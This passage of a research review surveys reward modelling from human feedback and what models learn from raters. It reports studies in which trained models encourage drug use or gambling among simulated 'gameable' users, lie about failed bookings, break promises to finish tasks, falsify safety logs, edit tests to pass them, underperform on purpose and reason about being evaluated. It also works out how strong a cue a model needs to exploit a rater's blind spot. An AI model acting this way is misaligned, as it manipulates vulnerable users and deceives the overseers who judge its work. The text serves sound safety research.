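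Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, deliberately produced this kind of cancellation by simulating 60 users with conflicting tastes, who disagreed about which answer was better in 37% of the pairs. A single scoring rule fitted to everyone predicted 52% of new choices, little better than chance, while rules fitted to each user predicted 91%.

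A gap of zero can also mean that the raters have no preference. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with only one comparison per rater, it is impossible to tell an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough.

Real reward models don't always show the zero gap in scores that the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues found that theirs favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when they trained on every individual vote. If a reward model registered disagreement, the gap between its scores should be smaller on disputed pairs. But when the researchers used the gap to tell a disputed pair from an agreed one, they were right only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A likely reason is that each pair had only a few votes, so the reward model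 decided disputed pairs by features that raters commonly preferred across the dataset, such as length.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output. In the simplest version, it predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both spreads are 3, it predicts 59%. The spread represents disagreement, so it doesn't shrink to zero as votes accumulate.

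Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward model without information about which instructions each rater had followed. They then gave it jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

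| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

By itself, predicting a range made the reward model slightly worse. The improvement came from the cautious rule in the last row, which marks an answer down if some raters would probably object to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues only compared scores, so they didn't show that a chatbot trained this way would resist jailbreaks.

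Zhang and colleagues' versions distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones 58% to 65% of the time, and the best of them predicted raters' choices as well as ordinary reward models did. But votes alone don't determine the spreads. For example, doubling every average and every spread in the formula leaves all its predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse ratings of quality to determine them.

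A bell curve also has only one peak, while ratings often form separate clusters. About 24% of the answers that Wang and colleagues examined had both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model uses the same kind of method as image generators to produce 32 possible scores for each answer, which can form any number of clusters. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters were at most a point apart, so the clusters are a weak sign of real disagreement.

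Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with this reward model. It scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while a chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model built on the same underlying network scored 73.6. The default method averages the 32 scores into one, which discards the disagreement. Predicting disagreement therefore changes what a policy learns only if developers also decide how training should respond to it.

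### A reward model for each rater

Developers can also model each rater's preferences instead of pooling everyone's votes. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods. The simplest trains a separate reward model on each person's votes. Others train one network for everyone and put the rater's ID in front of the prompt, or learn a short list of numbers that represents each rater. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that infers such a list from a person's earlier choices, so it can also work for someone new.

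When raters strongly disagreed, the accuracy of personalisation methods differed by up to 36%. Training a separate reward model for each rater worked well, and methods that shared information between raters did up to 6% better. But personalisation lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. In two of the three datasets the raters were simulated, so they never contradicted themselves.

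Evidence from real people is less encouraging. Eldagla and colleagues split each person's scoring rule into a shared part and a personal part, then applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices from five countries. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted new choices about 3 points better than the reward model they started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal parts didn't help even for people who had made at least 200 choices, and adapting to a new user from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse.

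The method could find strong personal tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, its accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Real differences between people may be weaker or take a form the method can't represent.

They also found a bug behind some earlier, much better results for a method called LoRe. Its published code stored the rejected answers with stray brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. Fixing the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

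In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed a language model a few of a person's past judgements and asked it to predict the next one. With eight examples and the person's own account of their reasons, the model correctly predicted 58% of judgements about harmlessness, compared with 48% without the examples. But averaged over all the versions they tried, the predictions were no better than always guessing that person's most common verdict.

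Some ratings reflect no stable preference, and a reward model trained on them would fit noise. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that developers should check for a stable preference before fitting a reward model to an individual.

### Written rules and other ways of voting

Developers can settle disagreements in writing instead of predicting them. A rule might require raters to follow a project's existing style and, if there is none, to prefer comments only on steps that aren't obvious. Whether raters apply the rule correctly then doesn't depend on their own taste. *Multimodal RewardBench* reduced disagreement in this way by giving raters clearer guidance.

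In constitutional AI, a model judges outputs by a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that this moves the problem from judging outputs to choosing principles. People have to agree on the principles, and someone has to decide which takes priority when two conflict. For example, "explain your code" and "be concise" conflict over whether to add comments, so a further rule has to rank them.

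Zhang and colleagues discuss two rules for disputed cases, which are to refuse if any user thinks the model should and to ask for clarification if a request is ambiguous. Language models used as judges tended to give lower scores to answers that followed these rules. On ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several readings scored 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification scored 6.94. In a sample of the most divisive prompts from one benchmark, the judge preferred the compliant answer in every dispute over whether to refuse. The study used the judge only for evaluation, but a developer who used it to assign rewards would probably train the model not to follow either rule.

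Developers can also change how the votes are counted. Nash learning from human feedback uses no scores and trains a policy to win head-to-head comparisons against any rival policy. In the example with three outputs, the policy would write a. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, it writes each of them some of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups of raters in proportion to their size. In the example, the model would then write a about 60% of the time and b about 40%.

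### Whether to keep the disagreement

A model that gives everyone the same answer can serve some people badly every time, which is the case for preserving disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to avoid this. A model can present the range of reasonable views in one answer (Overton pluralism), take the perspective the user asks for (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people in the population would (distributional pluralism). The survey adds that developers must say whose preferences define success. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges them to publish each rater's labels, since nobody can recover individual opinions from an average.

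One argument for resolving disagreement between raters is that a model often has to choose one action. A program either deletes a user's old files or keeps them, and describing both views doesn't decide which to do. Choosing at random can also serve people worse than always making the same choice. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a model that picks randomly in those proportions gives people their first choice 52% of the time, while one that always picks A does so 60% of the time.

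The subject of the disagreement also matters. Raters agreed completely on 87% of the harmlessness comparisons that Wang and colleagues examined in MultiPref, but they often split over helpfulness. Personalisation therefore has few differences in taste to serve on questions of harm, and Dong and colleagues found that it can make models worse on them. The evidence favours keeping disagreements about style and resolving those about safety or whether a program works.

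Some proposals model each rater's opinions separately but still give the policy a single verdict. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), for example, fits a reward model to each rater and then has these models vote as a jury. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can account for diverse preferences and still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

### The cost of telling a model who is judging

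When raters make only random mistakes, a model gains nothing by knowing which of them will judge it, but it can gain when raters disagree about what they want. Suppose 60% of raters reward sparse comments, 40% reward heavy ones, and matching the rater's preference earns a reward of 1. A policy that doesn't know who is judging can average at most 0.6. If developers tell it who is judging, it can average 1, but only by changing its style to suit the rater. Giving the rater's identity only to the reward model doesn't have this effect, because the policy still has to choose one style for everyone.

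Models can learn to match individual raters, though not easily from a rater's ID alone. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained small language models to imitate particular raters, who judged how pairs of sentences were related. One model's agreement with the rater it was imitating rose from 47% to 64% when it had a separate set of added weights for each rater. A version that used the same weights for all raters and received only the rater's ID distinguished between them much less clearly.

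Users want code comments that suit their tastes, and a personal reward model can learn those tastes. But it learns a rater's blind spots in the same way. If a rater never tests programs on an empty list, a policy that is given the rater's identity can learn to write the comments they like while leaving in a bug they won't notice, and to fix that bug for anyone who would check. Removing the raters' names after training might not stop this, because the model could identify raters from other cues.

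## Whether a model can tell who will judge it

A model can exploit a particular rater's mistakes only if something in its input shows who that rater is. The cue could be a name, a stored note about the user or a habit of phrasing. The rarer the mistake, the stronger the cue has to be, because a model that guesses wrong loses reward from raters who don't make that mistake.

### How strong a cue has to be

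Suppose 2% of users reward a harmful answer, the other 98% punish it by the same amount, and a harmless answer earns nothing from anyone. Giving everyone the harmful answer loses reward with 49 users for each one it pleases. Giving it only to users who show a certain cue pays if more than half of them belong to the 2%. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a user with the cue is one of the 2% = (0.02 / 0.98) × L = L / 49

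where L is how many times as common the cue is among the 2% as among everyone else. The cue therefore has to be more than 49 times as common among them. Take 1,000 users and a cue that 60% of the 2% show. If 1% of the others also show it, it picks out 12 users who reward the harmful answer and about 10 who punish it, so tailoring just pays. If 2% of the others show it, the numbers are 12 and about 20, and the model earns more by ignoring the cue.

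Several weak cues can together be strong evidence. When cues are independent, their values of L multiply, so three cues that are each four times as common among the 2% give an L of 64. How large L has to be depends on how many points the harmful answer gains and loses. If it gains five points with each of the 2% and loses only one with each of the others, L has to exceed only 9.8. Flattery is probably easier to target than encouragement to take drugs because most people mind it less, so it loses fewer points with them.

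With equal stakes, the required cue weakens quickly as the mistake becomes more common:

| Share of raters who reward the bad output | How many times as common the cue must be among them |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| More than 50% | No cue needed |

### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on users' ratings would teach it to treat some users worse than others. Language models played the users in four settings and rated each answer from 1 to 10.

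| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Support for a habit such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Getting the user to try it, since users who did so enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
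| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree even with extreme views |

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually see only one answer, so developers get no pairs to compare. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment. The researchers used the ten highest-rated conversations from each environment as good examples and the ten lowest-rated as bad ones. After one training pass on these examples, the updated model held new conversations for the next round.

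The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training and behaved well in nearly every case. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, it learned within a few rounds to give them. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters did the same.

Few real users would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues then ran a version in which most therapy users wanted the chatbot to talk them out of their habits. The others, whom the paper calls gameable, wanted its approval. Before each message, the model saw notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

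In a version with 10% gameable users, the trained model answered a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered about taking a small amount to get through the week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

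The way Williams and colleagues selected conversations probably made rare users easier to learn from. A mixed batch of 160 conversations would include about three with gameable users. If all three were among the ten highest-rated, 2% of the users would supply 30% of the good examples.

### What the model needed to know about users

Another language model had written the character traits to separate the two groups, so the traits were a nearly perfect cue to which group a user belonged to. Williams and colleagues worried that the word "gullible" might also make the groups too easy to tell apart, so they tried four other versions in which half of the users were gameable.

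In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful, so that it tried fewer harmful answers. In a second version, there were no notes, but the user's message made it fairly clear who wanted approval, and the model again learned quickly. In a third, the messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had to answer immediately but managed easily when the conversation lasted two turns.

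In the last version, both groups of users opened with identical messages, so the model could tell the groups apart only by the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

These versions show that the cue need not mention gullibility, but they are a much easier test than the version in which only 2% of users were gameable. When half of the users are gameable, any cue that is more common among them is enough for targeting. In the version with identical openings, harmful behaviour was only 3.75 times as common with gameable users. If a model told users apart no better than this and only 2% were gameable, it would behave harmfully towards about 13 other users for each gameable one and lose reward overall. The model might instead learn to act only on the clearest signs, and Williams and colleagues expect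 the percentages to depend on the mix of users. However, they showed targeting of a 2% minority only with explicit notes.

In the version with colours, the model could have learned whom to target from rewards alone, without any concept of a rater, since nothing about liking red suggests that someone wants to hear that gambling is fine. The arithmetic models learned to write "python" in much the same way. When Williams and colleagues asked trained models to reason privately before answering, the models nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In rare cases they wrote of exploiting the user's weaknesses. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

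### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about its bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. For example, it questioned their travel plans.

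Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test often barely changed, and the scores of the model trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original model's. The test prompts are things like quiz questions or requests for feedback on poems. They contain no information about the user's character, so they lack the cue that sets off the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They recommend inspecting outputs on the kind of conversations used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

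The study used simulated users. Williams and colleagues say that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and ethically difficult, and they argue that their result matters as long as a small minority rates answers this way. But the model must also be able to recognise that minority, and the study can't show how recognisable real users are because its simulated users' traits were written for the experiment.

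### A follow-up with eleven models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained eleven chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users in each setting were gameable. In the therapy setting, notes described the user, as before. In the other two, the only cue was how the user wrote. Users asking for advice sounded either cautious or eager for validation, and those asking about politics sounded either open-minded or entrenched.

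The measure was how much more harmful the answers to gameable users were than the answers to other users. Larger models usually had a smaller value of this gap in the therapy setting, where the rank correlation between model size and gap was −0.84. They usually had a larger gap in the advice setting (0.81) and the political setting (0.72). A rank correlation runs from −1, when the two orders are exactly opposite, to 1, when they match.

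To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice setting more like the therapy setting in steps. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only after they also added notes about the user's character and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models are more cautious when told explicitly that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting tone. This would explain the earlier finding that models learned faster from colours than from the word "gullible". The combination is worrying because real users are more likely to reveal their vulnerability through tone than through a label.

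The caution came from safety training, since two models of about 7 billion parameters that lacked this training developed large gaps even in the therapy setting. It was hard to predict how well the caution would last. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up exploiting gameable users more than still smaller models did. Of the seven safety tests that Eshuijs and colleagues compared with the results, a sycophancy test predicted them best, but it worked well only in the advice setting.

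Eshuijs and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation, which should make rare exploits harder to learn than the original method did. They used five answers to each user, and if all five are harmless, the update has no harmful answer to reinforce. The original method compared conversations with different users, so one unusual answer that delighted one user could become a training example. Their results show that targeting doesn't depend on the original selection method, at least when gameable users are common. Nobody has shown that this holds when gameable users make up 2% of all users.

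### Paid raters and what they leave behind

Most feedback used in training has come from paid raters, who Williams and colleagues think are harder to exploit than users. A model usually can't tell which rater will judge its answer, so it can't learn one rater's peculiarities, only mistakes that raise its reward on average across the whole pool.

But raters can be recognisable even without their names. Chen and colleagues, whose models learned to imitate individual raters, also tested how easily a classifier could identify them. The four raters had judged pairs of sentences and explained each verdict. For example, one tended to write longer explanations, and another used words such as "might" more often. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences themselves, the classifier identified the rater from a single verdict and explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.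 When it averaged 50 of a rater's verdicts and explanations, it was right 96.4% of the time.

This finding weakens the argument from anonymity less than it might seem to. The rater's explanation exists only after they have seen an output, so the model can't use it when writing that output. One explanation is also weak evidence. If the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the other three people, it is about 3.9 times as likely to name a given person when that person wrote the explanation as when someone else did. That would be enough to exploit a mistake that 30% of raters make, but not one that 10% make. A model that recognises a rater may also still not know what they will approve. He and colleagues predicted raters' judgements with only modest accuracy even when they used each rater's past judgements, and adding records of how the rater had inspected each task often made the predictions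 worse.

The argument is weaker when raters write the prompts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that raters who talk to the model they are rating reveal something about themselves before it answers. If three messages each contained an independent cue as strong as one of Chen and colleagues' explanations, together they would give an L of about 59, enough for the model to exploit a mistake that only one rater in fifty makes. Messages from one conversation are not fully independent, so the model would probably need more than three.

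*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbots behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some paid raters read finished conversations, while others chatted with a character and judged its replies after each turn. In a separate task, raters mildly challenged the character to see whether it would stay in role. Those challenges could signal to the model that it was talking to a rater.

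A model could adapt to raters who share a blind spot even if none of them judged it during reinforcement learning. A reward model receives the same messages as the policy. If those raters also write in a similar way, the reward model can learn to score answers to that kind of message differently, and the policy can learn to match those scores. After release, the policy would treat any user who writes that way like those raters.

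So far there is no sign that chatting makes raters' choices easier to predict. The latest of Meta's reward models in the comparison predicted 65% of choices by raters who chatted and 75% of choices by raters who read finished conversations. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the way live conversations change.

### Memory and ratings in real products

When feedback comes from thumbs-up buttons, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. Many chatbots also keep notes about their users and add them to the prompt, much like the set-up in the therapy experiment. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history and that Meta's AI app uses data from Facebook and Instagram.

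In one study, 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without this history. A short profile drawn from the history increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Part of such an increase may not depend on the particular user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after made-up conversations that contained no information about the person.

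A second test comes closer to measuring tailoring. Participants rated how well explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model the history made its explanations reflect those views more, but only when the model could infer them. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

Other researchers have begun to treat this as a separate fault. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should not depend on them. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy when models used memory systems than when they were simply given the old conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from conversations. Those notes may keep a user's opinion and drop the discussion around it, but this explanation is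 a guess. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can ignore, limit or update a memory when it should, and still use it when it is relevant.

These studies show that models use what they know about a user, sometimes in ways that harm the user, but not that the models learned to do so because those users gave better ratings.

Meta's experience shows that real ratings do contain some cues. Nie and colleagues trained networks to predict users' thumbs-ups and found that the share of positive ratings varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or requests for images. A network could therefore predict approval partly by recognising the type of conversation, whatever the quality of the reply. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common, so the predictions favoured flattery. In both cases the cue was the situation, not a group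 of users who were easy to please. Meta decided that these networks were too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help select training examples.

### What would show targeting in a deployed model

Evidence of targeting would have to show that a model treats one group of users worse than a matched group, and that training on the users' own ratings caused the difference. The flattery that followed OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o isn't such evidence, because a model can flatter everyone without telling users apart.

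Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, provide a good method for the first part. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then gave 15 models a hidden sales goal, which was always the option the model didn't recommend when left alone. The outcome was how often a reply used the customer's situation as a reason to choose that option:

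targeting = (rise in the rate for vulnerable customers) − (rise in the rate for matched customers)

Each rise is the rate with the hidden goal minus the rate without it. Subtracting the second rise removes any increase in pushiness that affects everyone.

Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers who mentioned distress or money trouble. Across the nine open models, the effect averaged 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject were 3.4 points less likely to be targeted than matched customers. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1-mini targeted customers, but GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to target those short of money, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the hidden goal. So models can readily use a single sentence to decide whom to pressure, and developers can apparently train them not to. But the models were instructed to pursue the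 goal, and the customers were invented and gave no ratings.

The same subtraction would work for training on user feedback, comparing the model before and after training instead of without and with a goal. Suppose a model endorses a reckless plan for 5% of both anxious and calm users before training, and for 20% of anxious users and 8% of calm ones afterwards. The rate rose by 15 points for anxious users and 3 for calm ones, so the targeting effect is 12 points. To show that the ratings caused it, developers would also need a copy of the model trained the same way but without the ratings, and evidence that anxious users rated such endorsements more highly. A stronger test would be a new training run in which calm users gave these endorsements the higher ratings, to see whether the model switched to targeting them.

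No public study of a deployed model appears to do this, and outsiders would struggle to do it from conversations alone. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to tell whether a sales push came from a hidden instruction or from the model's own tendencies. When the instruction also told the model to sound neutral, the detectors were weak. Given two pushy replies, only one of which came from the instruction, they picked the right one 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training detectors on several styles of instruction raised the 53% to 84%, but that requires examples whose cause is already known. For a model trained on its users' ratings, the developer is the one with the earlier versions of the model and the rated conversations.

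## Whether trained models follow the grader or accept correction

A model that endorses reckless plans only for anxious users might be seeking their approval, or it might have learned a habit that anxious wording triggers. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because a model that serves people and a model that serves its grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what people want. Testing the model on cases where the grader rewards something else doesn't fully solve the problem, since a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers will approve. One way round this is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its grader.

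### Training copies on opposite beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards guide its behaviour. A model that writes "python" out of habit isn't reward-seeking by this definition, even if the habit earns a lot of reward.

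In their simplest test, the researchers look at whether a model builds a Python list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension, which is a matter of taste. They train one copy of the model on documents that imply that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents that imply the reverse. Both copies then get the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preference. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader, and if it writes fewer, the model is following users.

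The documents, about 4,600 for each side, are invented news articles, company memos, training manuals and similar texts. They describe what graders and users favour but never how an AI behaves, so a model can't pass the test by imitating an AI in the text. If Højmark and colleagues had put the preferences in the prompt instead, a model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test, because many of the claims are implausible (in some documents OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks).

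The two preferences have to conflict because a model can otherwise infer one party's wishes from the other's. In early trials, the documents covered one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that aimed to help users could likewise infer that the grader probably rewards what users like. Telling the model that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards prevents this inference.

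The result is a difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds make features with different starting rates comparable, since a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% both count as 1.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For example, when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions, the version trained to please the grader shifted by 81 percentage points towards the grader. But on the three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark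 and colleagues think that this version had learned its preference poorly and that the original model already favoured the grader. A change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the size of any one gap, because a quirk in the documents would affect both versions.

### Broken promises in o3

The main results concern o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. The researchers used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a stretch of that training before any safety training.

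In one test, the model has to finish a programming task but lacks permission to use the file-editing tool it needs. A supervisor will grant permission only if the model promises never to use the tool, so the model can finish the task only by breaking its promise. Before the test, one copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column converts the rates into log-odds.

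| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one selected example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader runs tests, and decided to make a promise and then break it. The pattern recurred in a second test, where a model could avoid a penalty by falsifying safety logs.

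The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. That is good news in one respect, since the model readily became honest. But its honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded, and the leadership's wishes, which opposed what the grader rewarded in each case, had little effect.

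### Coding style, and pairs without a grader

A model might simply become more responsive to every authority as it trains. To test this, Højmark and colleagues set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law against one another in all six possible pairs. The conflicts were over three matters of code style (comprehensions, quotation marks and error handling). The experiment took 36 trained copies of the model per checkpoint and measured the style of the code on 14 tests.

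In the three pairs that included the grader, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over training, with an estimated probability of growth of practically 100% in each pair. In the three pairs without the grader, the gaps changed comparatively little, with probabilities of growth between 62% and 98%. So training mainly increased the grader's influence, though not on every test. The evidence of growth was weak on ordinary programming exercises, and the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew on one test that mixed code with a moral dilemma.

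The most serious rival explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. On the ten tests that posed an ethical conflict, the documents came up in about 11% of the late checkpoint's longest reasoning, compared with 1% of the early one's. When Højmark and colleagues counted only outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each pair that included the grader. This support is limited, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on any of those ten tests. The gap also grew among outputs with equally long reasoning, and when the researchers measured it in plain percentages. They have not yet tested the grader against another authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

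### Training on tests a model can edit

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks where the grader accepted any solution that passed the tests. The models could edit the tests, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues then compared each reward-hacking model with its original version.

| Model | Average shift towards the grader, original | Average shift towards the grader, reward hacker |
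|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures are for comprehensions on the short Python tasks, averaged over the three pairs that include the grader. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests. This result comes closest to showing that a faulty grader teaches a model to aim for what graders reward. But the comparison was with the original models, not with models given the same training on tests they couldn't edit, so the rise might come partly from more practice at being graded, whether or not the grader could be fooled.

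The o3 results have the same gap. Højmark and colleagues compared early with late checkpoints and original models with reward hackers, but they did not vary how often the grader was wrong in either comparison. The experiments that did vary it, such as Egashira and colleagues' work on decimal sums, measured accuracy but not what the models believed about their graders.

Højmark and colleagues list further limits. The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. They also had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could just mean that this training hadn't worked. Their definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake, as Wentworth expects, and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, a possibility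 Cotra raised.

### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which gives a more direct but less reliable view of the same tendency. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), researchers at OpenAI examined o3's reasoning over the same stretch of training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run after a program is submitted. Metagaming became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. In alignment tests, the share of outputs that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that kind.

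Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also grew in a test where the length stayed about the same. Incentives seem to affect it. In one test, the model's talk of being evaluated increased over training when it read that a high score on a set of questions would stop its release, but not when it read that a low score would.

During this stretch of training, the researchers rarely saw o3 succeed in cheating a grader. This counts somewhat against the simplest version of the view that grader mistakes teach a model to study its raters, though a few undetected mistakes may be enough. But even when the grader is always right, working out how it will check an answer helps a model see which requirements matter. A perfectly accurate grader might therefore teach a model to think about graders, and mistakes would mainly affect how the model uses what it learns.

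Later alignment training had mixed effects. On the test that involved falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of outputs in the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a programming task that couldn't be done, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The large improvement on the log test may have come from the model learning to behave well for good reasons, or the model may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell these explanations apart.

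Models can also aim their actions at the grader more often than their written reasoning shows. On the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of outputs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They therefore aimed at the grader without mentioning it in at least 7% of outputs.

### An objection from ordinary use

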